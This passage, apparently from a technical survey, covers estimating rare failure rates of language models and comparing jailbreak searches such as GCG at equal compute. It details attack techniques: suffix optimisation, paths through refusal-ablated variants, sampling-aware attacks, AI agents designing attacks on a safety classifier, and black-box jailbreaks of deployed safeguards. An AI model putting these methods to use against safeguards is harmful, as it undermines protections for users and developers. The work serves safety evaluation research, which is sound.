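4. Move each copy with many small random steps, using a Metropolis rule to preserve the original distribution and rejecting any step that takes the score below the level.
5. Set the next level at the score that the new top 10% reach, and repeat until the level reaches 0.

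The failure rate is the product of the shares that passed each level. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0, this is

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level).

In splitting, the level serves as the path parameter, and the survivors of each level are the warm start for the next. Splitting follows the changing distribution with a population of strings, where annealing uses a single string, so it can estimate how much of the distribution remains by counting survivors.

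Five levels that each pass a tenth of the inputs give a rate of 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. To find the error, suppose there are 1,000 independent samples at each level. The squared relative error at one level is

(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009.

The squared relative errors of the five levels add up to 0.045, so the relative error of the full estimate is the square root of this, about 21%. With n plain samples, the squared relative error is about 1/(10⁻⁵ × n), so plain sampling needs about 2.2 million samples to match the accuracy that splitting reaches with 5,000.

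This calculation understates how many samples splitting needs, because the samples after the first level are not independent. If the 1,000 copies barely differ from the 100 survivors, they provide only about as much information as 100 independent samples. The squared relative error is then 0.09 at each of the last four levels, and the overall relative error rises to 61%.

The run needs more evaluations when each copy moves more steps. With ten steps per copy, it needs 41,000, still 54 times fewer than plain sampling. With 1,000 steps per copy, as in one of the experiments of Webb and colleagues, it needs about four million, which is more than plain sampling. For rarer failures, the method needs fewer evaluations than plain sampling even with 1,000 steps per copy. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, it takes eight million evaluations over nine levels, while plain sampling would need 12 billion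 for the same theoretical error of 28%.

A poor score can cause a larger error that is harder to notice. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a model print "hibiscus", and the score is the target loss. In a tenth of these prompts, the word becomes more likely as more of the prompt is about gardens. In the others, a particular six-digit code triggers the word, and changing any digit gives the prompt an ordinary score. The surviving prompts will move toward gardens, so the method will probably estimate a rate near one in a million, which is ten times too low. Repeated runs will give similar estimates because they all follow the same score.

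Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had established that 172 of 500 safety properties had counterexamples. Splitting found counterexamples for all 172, while plain sampling missed eight of the rarest even with ten billion samples. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On image classifiers, splitting needed more random steps to reach the same accuracy when inputs had more dimensions.

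Some of the 500 properties had no counterexamples, and the basic algorithm would have run forever on them. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero, which does not prove that no failure exists. They warn that if someone is actively looking for a failure, the nearest counterexample may matter more than the overall rate, and it may lie in a region too small for the method to reach.

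### Finding a score for text

Splitting is harder to apply to text, partly because the random steps have to be small and a token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. RareTrap, the method that Eshra and colleagues use to estimate rates under their constructed distribution, solves this by taking its steps in a space of real numbers. A fixed formula converts each point in that space into one vector per position in the prompt, and the method picks the token nearest to each vector, so each point determines a whole prompt. A small step may change several tokens or none.

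RareTrap needs access only to the tested model's replies. Eshra and colleagues used it on ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. Such small runs can give only rough estimates. Even if a run had two levels with 100 independent samples each, and a tenth passed each level, the relative error would be 42%.

The two behaviours chosen, excessively long output and repetition, are unusually suitable for splitting because they come in degrees, which many harmful actions do not. For example, a reply of 2,000 tokens is closer to one of 4,000 than a reply of 50 is.

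The perfect score for a partly written response would be the probability that it ends in failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues explain that nobody can compute this exactly, because that means summing over all possible continuations, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Before the first token, the score equals the failure rate, so calculating it requires solving the original problem. Training another model to predict the score would need examples of failures, which are scarce.

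An approximate score can still help direct sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget toward those that seem more likely to end in failure. When a weighted-ensemble method copies a response, it divides the response's statistical weight among the copies, so copying does not inflate the estimated failure rate. The method needs no second model, unlike importance sampling with an unsafe model. In experiments on safety tasks with both small and large models, its estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling.

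### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a model's internal activations rather than to discrete text. Their method, GA-AMLS, works with the vector just before the model's final normalisation and conversion to logits. They record this vector for 65,536 inputs, rescale it so that its coordinates have similar spreads, and model the distribution of each coordinate as a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so it reaches 0 when the target token becomes the most likely.

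A run starts with 2,000 recorded activations. At each level it discards those with low scores, copies the rest and tries to move each copy 900 times. Each move combines random noise with a small gradient step toward more typical activations, as measured by the fitted curves. A Metropolis rule then accepts or rejects the move, and always rejects it if the new score is below the current level. The gradient step keeps the activations plausible, and only the rising levels push them toward the target token.

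Parulekar and Liu also propose a new way to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton had used a loss that becomes infinite if an estimator returns zero, which their importance samplers often did. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. A tester with a real model could not fit such a formula, because the true probabilities are what the test is supposed to find.

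The new loss, called Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, is finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the relative penalty for overestimates and underestimates. A further factor makes the same relative error cost about the same for common and rare events. Ignoring the tiny effect of ε, the losses for tenfold errors are:

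| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Wu and Hilton used this loss with α = 2 and ε = 0. The rule is proper, meaning that an estimator has the lowest expected loss when it reports its actual estimate.

Parulekar and Liu used the same eight input distributions and the same three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The average losses with α = 1.5 were:

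| Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer | 455.9 | 225.3 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 2 layers | 453.0 | 443.0 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| 4 layers | 380.2 | 706.7 | 47.0 | 27.6 |

Here the importance samplers do much worse than QLD, the reverse of the original ranking. The main reason is probably that their estimates of zero are no longer corrected. Fixing a bug in the original code also improved QLD. The size of the gap depends on ε. With the value used here, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵, and a larger ε would reduce both penalties. The results are better read as evidence that importance sampling often finds nothing in this range than as a measure of how many times worse it is.

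The choice between QLD and GA-AMLS depends on which errors matter more. QLD tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. When the loss penalises underestimates more heavily (α = 2), QLD's average loss on the one-layer model was 7.9, compared with 670 for GA-AMLS. A developer who cannot accept a missed risk might therefore prefer QLD. GA-AMLS is less biased, so it might be better for deciding which of many possible failures to investigate.

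The near tie on the two-layer model comes mostly from one input distribution, random hexadecimal characters, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD 66. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD 52. The fitted curves seem to have caused GA-AMLS's poor result on the hexadecimal distribution. In a separate check on 12 target tokens from that distribution, 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With ordinary bell curves, which have thinner tails, 92% were. When the coordinates were allowed to take extreme values together, none were.

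Repeating the runs would not have revealed these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times per token, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in error. The rest came from differences between tokens, so the method could be consistently wrong about a particular token.

The reference probabilities are uncertain too. For a target with probability 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference samples should contain only about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model with α = 1.5. It still had an advantage when they gave rarer events more weight.

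GA-AMLS is also slow, taking 408 seconds per target token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS. It used over a hundred times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS. With that much computation, plain sampling could probably make several million model calls, enough to measure a probability of 10⁻⁵ fairly well, so the extra computation makes sense mainly for the rarest tokens.

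The method estimates a rate under the fitted curves, and its hardest problem is that some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. The evidence so far is also limited to single tokens in very small models.

### Extending a line from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate rates for a full-sized model by following a path from a less safe variant. A rollout is one sampled response. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, mixes the logits of the two models before choosing each token:

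mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × variant logits.

The mixed model is the less safe variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the SPB loss.) Checkpoint-GCG can build a similar path by interpolating the weights, but mixing logits works even if the two models store their weights differently, as long as they share a vocabulary.

For a choice between two tokens, we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose the variant scores "hibiscus" 2 points above "no", and the original scores it 8 points below. The gap at α is then 2 − 10α, so the probability of "hibiscus" is 1/(1 + exp(10α − 2)).

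| α | Gap | Probability of "hibiscus" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 0.75 | −5.5 | 0.41% |
| 1 | −8 | 0.034% |

Once the probability is small, its logarithm is almost equal to the gap, which changes linearly. This may explain why the logarithm of the failure rate for whole responses might also change linearly, but it does not prove that it does, since a response involves many choices and a failure can take many forms. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the failure rate was roughly linear in α when the rate was below 50%.

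The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves toward the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten rollouts at each step, until at least half are failures. It then moves back toward the original model, drawing between 13 and 100 rollouts per step, and stops at the first step with no failures. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the nonzero failure rates and extends it to α = 1.

Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using 200 requests from HarmBench. The variant was a copy of the model with the direction associated with refusal removed. Requests that the original model never complied with in 100 rollouts were split into two groups, depending on whether it complied at least once in 100,000. The method separated the groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts.

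The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a method predicts a higher rate for a randomly chosen request from the failing group than for one from the other group. AUROC depends only on how the method ranks requests, so it would be the same if every predicted rate were 1,000 times too high. The result therefore supports using the method to decide which prompts to test further, but it does not show how accurate the predicted rates are.

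The comparison also favours the new method in two ways. Each mixed rollout runs both models, so if they are the same size, 30 times fewer rollouts means about 15 times less computation. The importance-sampling baseline, which did worse, used the fully weakened model as its proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. No study has yet compared the two methods with both well tuned.

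Small measurement errors can greatly change the predicted rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1.6% at α = 0.6. In base-10 logarithms these are −1 and −1.8, so a line through them falls by 0.8 for every 0.1 of α and reaches −5 at α = 1, for a predicted rate of 10⁻⁵. If the tester measures 3% at α = 0.6 instead of 1.6%, the line falls only to −3.6, and the predicted rate is about 24 times higher.

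With 100 rollouts, such a mistake is quite likely. The expected number of failures at α = 0.6 is 1.6, and there is a 21% chance of seeing three or more. If the rate at α = 0.5 is exactly right, the possible predictions include:

| Failures in 100 rollouts at α = 0.6 | Predicted rate for the original model |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,100 |

Fitting more than two points reduces this error, and so does spending more rollouts on the points closest to α = 1. But stopping at the first zero can bias the measured rates at those points. If the true rate at a point is 0.5%, a sample of 100 rollouts has a 61% chance of containing no failures, and the fit then leaves that point out. Otherwise, the measured rate is at least 1%, twice the true value. The last point in the fit will therefore tend to be too high, and so will the predicted rate.

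The line can also miss failures unrelated to the difference between the two models. Suppose the original model has a separate fault that causes one failure in 10,000 rollouts at every α. The fault would be too small to notice at α = 0.6, where the total rate is 1.6%, but at α = 1 it would raise the true rate to 0.00011, 11 times the prediction. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight-line pattern is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. A tester can check the pattern by measuring the rate at one more point close to α = 1 before trusting the extrapolation.

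The method could also estimate how often an entire red-teaming pipeline succeeds. Pernice and Aranguri suggest running the pipeline on the mixed models, measuring how often it finds any failure, and extrapolating to the original model. They have not yet tested this, but it would give a tester whose search found nothing some idea of how close it came.

### Forecasting over the number of queries

Jones and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and extrapolate how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. For example, the best of 100 queries might elicit the failure at most once in a million samples, while the best of 100,000 might elicit it once in a hundred.

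Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds grows linearly with log n when n is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to larger n.

With each tenfold step in rarity, the size of the elicitation probability's exponent shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast for one query in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴·⁵, and for one in 100,000 it is about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400.

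The queries came from a language model asked to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all test and deployment sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits one bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

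Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 responses per query and looked for a keyword in each. Their predictions of the worst elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

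The forecasts depend on ten queries, so a different test set could change them considerably. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, so the fitted line no longer applies if users start sharing a new jailbreak. The largest deployments in the tests were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, so forecasts for billions of queries assume the pattern continues much further than anyone has checked.

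Pernice and Aranguri's Logit Path Extrapolation estimates the failure rate of one known prompt, while these forecasts estimate how bad the worst unseen prompt will be. The forecasts require an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating each one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Logit Path Extrapolation might supply these probabilities with less, but its random errors would distort the fitted line, because the ten highest estimates would include prompts that only looked dangerous by chance.

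Angell and colleagues tried a similar combination with importance sampling. They estimated the harm probability for 7,725 paraphrased requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest. If 1% of queries have a harm probability above some threshold, for example, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions were reliable at several thresholds, but the paraphrases in both groups came from the same 309 requests, so the unseen queries were easier to predict than entirely new ones would be.

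The forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack queries on a fixed budget. The forecast-based choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was usually better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was correct 79% of the time.

### Which methods also produce a failure input

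Only some of these estimators also give the developer an example of the failure to work on.

| Method | What the tester has besides the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Importance sampling over inputs (ITGIS, MHIS) | Failure inputs, if it finds any |
| Importance sampling over responses | Harmful responses to a known prompt |
| Multilevel splitting over inputs | Failure inputs, if it reaches the last level |
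| Weighted Ensemble | Harmful responses from the original model, if it reaches any |
| Splitting among activations (GA-AMLS) | Activations that may match no text |
| QLD | Nothing |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Harmful responses from mixed models |
| Forecasts over the number of queries | The riskiest queries in the test set |

Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its own estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate depends on the failures already found. Methods such as QLD can estimate the rate without a failure input, so they could in principle guide training even when no search can find one.

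A harmful response from a proposal or a mixed model might be one that the original model would produce only once in 10³⁰ samples, so the tester needs to check its probability under the original model. Running the original model over the response gives this probability exactly. With importance sampling, the tester can also resample the harmful responses in proportion to their weights. This gives an approximate sample of the failures that the original model would produce, provided the proposal has not missed an important kind.

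## Comparing methods at equal cost

A continuation method can beat plain GCG because the path leads to better suffixes or because it used more computation. Published comparisons often do not rule out either explanation. In their evaluation of functional homotopy, for example, Wang and colleagues did not count the steps used in failed attempts.

The number of responses each method can draw may change which one looks best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that rewrites requests with DeepInception, which wraps them in a fictional story. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack led by 32 points when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception could draw only one. The rewriting attack trailed by 50 points when each could draw at most five, but this change also cut its number of separate searches from five to one.

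Methods can use different amounts of compute even when they are tested with the same requests and judge. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations still run each attack with its original search settings. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) deliberately keeps those settings to reproduce published attacks faithfully, but reports the average tokens per query alongside each success rate.

### Counting the cost

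A convenient unit of compute is one forward pass of the tested model over the prompt, suffix and target. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes twice as many. A GCG step with the usual 512 candidates therefore takes 515 units, three for the gradient and one for each candidate.

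Suppose a tester tunes weakened copies of a model on 8,000 short examples and uses them to attack 50 prompts. On a typical prompt, the search spends 110 steps on attempts that succeed and 200 on attempts it abandons. The cost per prompt is:

| Item | Calculation | Units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the weakened copies | 8,000 × 3 / 50 | 480 |
| Successful attempts | 110 × 515 | 56,650 |
| Abandoned attempts | 200 × 515 | 103,000 |
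| Total | | 160,130 |

A fair comparison gives plain GCG 311 steps rather than 110. Preparation adds little compute per prompt here because 50 prompts share it, but for a single prompt it would take as much compute as 47 steps. If the developer saved the checkpoints during ordinary training, they require no extra compute.

The average step count should also include prompts on which the search fails. If a method succeeds on half its prompts after 100 steps and runs to its limit of 1,000 on the others, it uses an average of 550 steps per prompt, or 1,100 per success. Averaging over the successes alone would give 100.

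Ehghaghi and colleagues include failed attacks and plot the success rate against the average computation used so far. Such a curve is especially important for continuation methods, which work on easier problems first and so may do worse than other methods at a small budget but better at a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar reversal between two models under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt. Qwen3-4B was harder to break than its safety-trained version at low budgets and easier at high ones.

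The judge can use more compute than the search. A GCG step with 128 candidates of 100 tokens takes about 13 trillion operations on a model with half a billion parameters. A judge with 8 billion parameters takes 32 trillion to read 2,000 tokens, so it makes sense to call it only when the loss is low. For the attacks that use the least compute, Ehghaghi and colleagues published totals that are too low to include judging at the input lengths they report, so their comparisons between these attacks and those that use more compute are uncertain.

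Comparisons between models must also account for the compute each pass takes. In the Qwen2.5 family, GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so much of the increase comes from each pass taking more compute rather than from a harder search.

Operation counts leave out the time to load checkpoints, so the tester should also record running time. Outsiders usually cannot calculate the number of operations for closed models. *Fair ASR* instead compares attacks by the number of calls to the tested model.

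### Four runs that isolate the path

Four runs with the same total budget can show where a gain comes from:

1. **Arbitrary start.** The search works on the real model from the beginning, starting from exclamation marks.
2. **Direct jump.** The search solves the easiest problem and takes that suffix straight to the real model.
3. **Full path.** The search visits the intermediate problems from easy to hard and ends on the real model.
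4. **Shuffled path.** The search solves the easiest problem, visits the same intermediate problems in random order and ends on the real model.

All four runs should use the same token search, suffix length and position. The two runs with intermediate problems also need the same limit on steps per problem and the same budget reserved for the real model. Otherwise the shuffled run might use up its budget on a hard problem early and never attack the real model. The tester should draw a new random order for each seed.

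The table gives invented results for 100 prompts.

| Arbitrary start | Direct jump | Full path | Shuffled path | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 22 | 70 | 25 | The order of the steps matters |
| 20 | 68 | 70 | 66 | The starting suffix accounts for the gain |
| 20 | 24 | 70 | 67 | The intermediate problems help in any order |
| 66 | 65 | 70 | 67 | The path adds little at equal cost |
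| 45 | 18 | 40 | 20 | The easy solution leads the search astray |

If the results match the second row, the tester could skip the intermediate problems. If they match the third, a search that lowers the average loss on several intermediate models at once would be worth trying. Real results may be mixed. For example, if the direct jump succeeded on 45 prompts, the full path on 70 and the shuffled path on 45, the starting suffix and the order of the steps would each have added 25 successes.

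The differences of a few prompts in the table could easily be due to chance. Since every run attacks the same prompts, the tester can count the prompts on which two runs disagree. Suppose the full path succeeds on 14 prompts where the direct jump fails, and the direct jump succeeds on 10 where the path fails. The path then leads by four prompts, but if each of those 24 prompts were equally likely to favor either method, a split at least that uneven would occur 54% of the time.

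Repeating each run with several seeds reduces the effect of luck, but five seeds on 100 prompts are not 500 independent tests, because some prompts are harder than others. The tester should average over seeds for each prompt before comparing methods. The prompts should also not have been used to tune the weakened copies, choose the checkpoints or set the search parameters.

The full experiment would take up to 1,000 GPU-hours, with four runs for each combination of 50 prompts and three seeds, and up to 2,000 three-second steps per run. Successful searches would stop early.

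In the closest published control, Yang and colleagues restarted GCG from exclamation marks at every checkpoint, and it stalled at the later ones. This shows that the carried-over suffix helped, but they ran the test on only one prompt. The result also does not show whether the search needed the intermediate models to find that suffix.

Research on training models gives a reason to include the shuffled run. Wu (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings of training examples, some from easy to hard. On standard benchmarks, random order did at least as well when the training set grew in the same way, which suggests that any benefit came from the growth. Easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or the data were noisy. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) reports a stronger effect of order. Training from easy to hard gave better results on hard examples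 than a fixed mixture of the same examples, and the reverse order often did harm. Order might matter more in a suffix search, because the search keeps only its latest string while a model's weights retain something of all its training, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Later training stages are also not always harder to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four successive stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Within ten GCG steps, they broke the base model on 100% of requests, the second stage on 31%, the third on 52% and the final model on 54%. A path in training order would therefore pass through its hardest problem, the second stage, before reaching the final model. Testing each checkpoint on a few prompts beforehand would reveal this.

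### How the judge changes the result

All four runs need the same judge. Tan and colleagues tested plain GCG, averaging over ten seeds. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, 93.3% of attacks succeeded when they counted any response without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, but only 62.6% did when GPT-4o judged the responses. They could not use phrase matching on GPT-OSS-20B, because the model rarely writes such phrases in its reasoning, and GPT-4o judged 4.0% of those attacks successful.

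Phrase matching can make a better optimiser look like a better attack, because a response can open with the target sentence and then give no help. Suppose one method gets this opening on 60 of 100 requests and real help on 40. Another method lowers the target loss further and gets the opening on 80, but still gets real help on only 40. Phrase matching would show a gain of about 20 points, while a judge that evaluates the content would show none. T-GCG followed a similar pattern, scoring higher than GCG when responses were checked for refusal phrases but not when GPT-4o judged them.

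Scores also differ between judges that evaluate the content. Nguyen and colleagues scored GCG with phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B using the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a test of how useful a harmful answer is.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refusal phrase | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
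| Qwen3-30B | 18% | 34% | 28% |

The two scoring methods differed most on an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu, which had a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% when Qwen3-30B graded the responses. In 31 of 50 responses, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

No fixed correction would remove these differences. The trained classifier gave the translation attack a much higher success rate than Qwen3-30B did, but it gave DeepInception 0%, compared with 37.3% from Qwen3-30B. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that judges that score well on ordinary harmful text can become unreliable on text that a model produces under attack. The tester should therefore label a sample of responses from each of the four runs by hand, without knowing which run produced them.

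Judging more responses also creates more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 responses from Llama 2 for each unaltered request, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by Qwen3-30B's judgments. Each run should therefore submit the same number of responses to the judge. A first comparison can avoid this problem by using "hibiscus" as the target.

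### Optimising a prompt or sampling its responses

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied how best to divide a tester's budget between improving the suffix and sampling more responses to it. They ran GCG and four other attacks on 100 harmful requests, using four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and sampled many responses to the successive prompts each attack produced.

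One GCG step took the same compute as drawing 92 responses of 256 tokens each. An AutoDAN step was equivalent to 322 such responses, and a PAIR step to 35. Yet an ordinary GCG run draws only one response, at the end.

In the table, the success rates are from Beyer and colleagues, and the costs follow from the ratio of 92 to 1.

| Model | 250 steps, 1 response | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 50 responses |
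| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 4% | 52% |
| Cost, in responses | 23,001 | 510 | 23,050 |

On the first two models, five optimisation steps with 50 sampled responses did better than 250 steps with one response, and used a forty-fifth of the compute. On the last model, sampling helped only after long optimisation. Circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful internal activations, kept attack success low in every column.

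In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, sampling raised success by as much as 37 points at equal computation, or matched the usual result with up to 100 times less. Matching it took the least computation when they drew 100 to 200 responses. For more ambitious targets, drawing even more responses worked better, up to the 500 they tested, so the best number may be higher. Drawing all the responses at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the run.

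Sampling alone has limits. Without any suffix, sampling 50 responses from Llama 3.1 broke it on 46% of requests, the same as after five GCG steps. Sampling 1,000 responses without a suffix raised this to 65%, while 50 responses after 250 GCG steps broke it on 79%.

The number of responses per request can also change which model looks safer. Gemma seemed harder to break than Llama 3.1 when each model gave one response per request, but easier when each gave 50. The comparison used 100 requests, so the second difference could be due to chance.

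Beyer and colleagues found that GCG mainly makes refusals less common. The answers that were not refusals became no more harmful as the search went on, which helps explain why phrase matching and content judges disagree. They also replaced the target loss with an objective that makes the first token of the response less predictable. After five steps and 50 sampled responses, the new objective broke Llama 3.1 on 64% of requests, compared with 46% for the usual target. With a single response, the two objectives did about equally well.

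In the four-run test, every run should therefore split its budget between searching and sampling in the same way, and the split should work well for the run with the arbitrary start. Checkpoint-GCG used greedy decoding, so its lead over plain GCG might shrink if both could sample. The right split also depends on what the tester wants to know. A suffix that causes one failure in 50 responses proves that the model can fail, but it would be less useful to an attacker than one that works every time.

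### Search algorithms devised by AI agents

*Claudini* limited each method in advance to 10¹⁷ operations per attack when forcing random tokens, and to three times as many when attacking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's safety classifier. The AI agents started with the code and results of 33 published methods. In each of about 100 rounds, they proposed a new search, tested it and used the result to plan the next one.

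On the classifier, the agents developed their methods on a single request, and *Claudini* tested them on 40 others.

| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAO-Attack | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| GCG with momentum | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agents' first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agents' second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

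The published methods had the lowest loss on the development request and the highest loss on the new requests, so a comparison on the development request alone would have ranked them wrongly.

The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high, because *Claudini* reports the variant from each run with the highest success rate on those same 40 requests. The lead over I-GCG is 13 requests, which is probably too large for this selection to explain. The results on the classifier also omit automatically tuned versions of the published methods. On random tokens, such tuning lowered the published methods' best average loss from 3.23 to 2.51, while the agents' best method reached 1.85. The budget per attack excludes the computation the agents used to develop their methods, just as a step count excludes the preparation of weakened copies.

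The agents mostly recombined existing ideas. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on random tokens was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

The best methods all used some kind of schedule. On the classifier, one of the two best methods changed two tokens at a time for most of the run, then one at a time near the end. The other tested fewer candidates and made smaller random changes as its budget ran down. The best methods on random tokens kept ADC's adaptive limit.

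None of them used simulated annealing. T-GCG, one of the published methods, did worse than GCG on all five models, with an average loss of 9.95 compared with 4.43. *Claudini* gives no result for a tuned T-GCG, so better settings might narrow the gap.

The second method on the classifier uses iterated local search, which is a legitimate warm start because the budget includes the steps that found the suffix, unlike the chain of warm starts that *Claudini* classed as cheating. A continuation method can likewise reuse its solutions if the tester counts all the steps used to find them.

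Several of the 33 published methods, including ADC, PGD and DeGCG, change the problem during the search, but none steps through weakened copies of a model. *Claudini* therefore gives no evidence on whether functional homotopy or Checkpoint-GCG would beat the agents' methods. A tester could combine the approaches by using one of the agents' discrete searches in all four runs.

### Beyond small open models

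The evidence for paths through weakened models comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers first studied many jailbreaks on models with much weaker safety training than modern models have, so older findings may no longer hold. Their own experiments also use small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Other searches have been tested on somewhat larger models. Tan and colleagues report a 4.0% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, but their runs were as short as those in their T-GCG test, so the result does not show how well the model would resist a longer search. *Claudini* reports a perfect score against a SecAlign model with 70 billion parameters, which shows that token searches can succeed on large models, though the test ran the model at reduced numerical precision to save memory. How much a path would improve results on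 such models is unknown.

Optimising a suffix on a small model and using it on a larger one takes less compute but is less effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and used them on Qwen3-8B, where the suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests. Further optimisation on the small model did not improve this result.

Automated search can also work against closed systems. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found that a fully automated attack with only black-box access could get past safeguards deployed by two leading AI companies.

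## How much of the failure space a search covers

Even a search that beats its rivals at equal cost may have missed most of a model's failures. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts, counts printing "hibiscus" as a failure, and finds one suffix that works on 95 of them. The tester could describe the coverage of this search in three ways:

| Meaning of coverage | What the tester needs to know | In the example |
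| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of test prompts broken | Whether the search succeeded on each prompt | 95% |
| Variety of failures found | How to sort failures into kinds | One suffix, so probably one kind |
| Share of existing failures found | How many failures exist | Unknown |

The attack success rate measures only the share of prompts broken. Most searches stop working on a prompt once they find one suffix that breaks it, so the rate does not reflect how many others would also work. Functional homotopy broke Llama-2 on 99.5% of requests, but that figure does not show whether its suffixes exploit one weakness or many.

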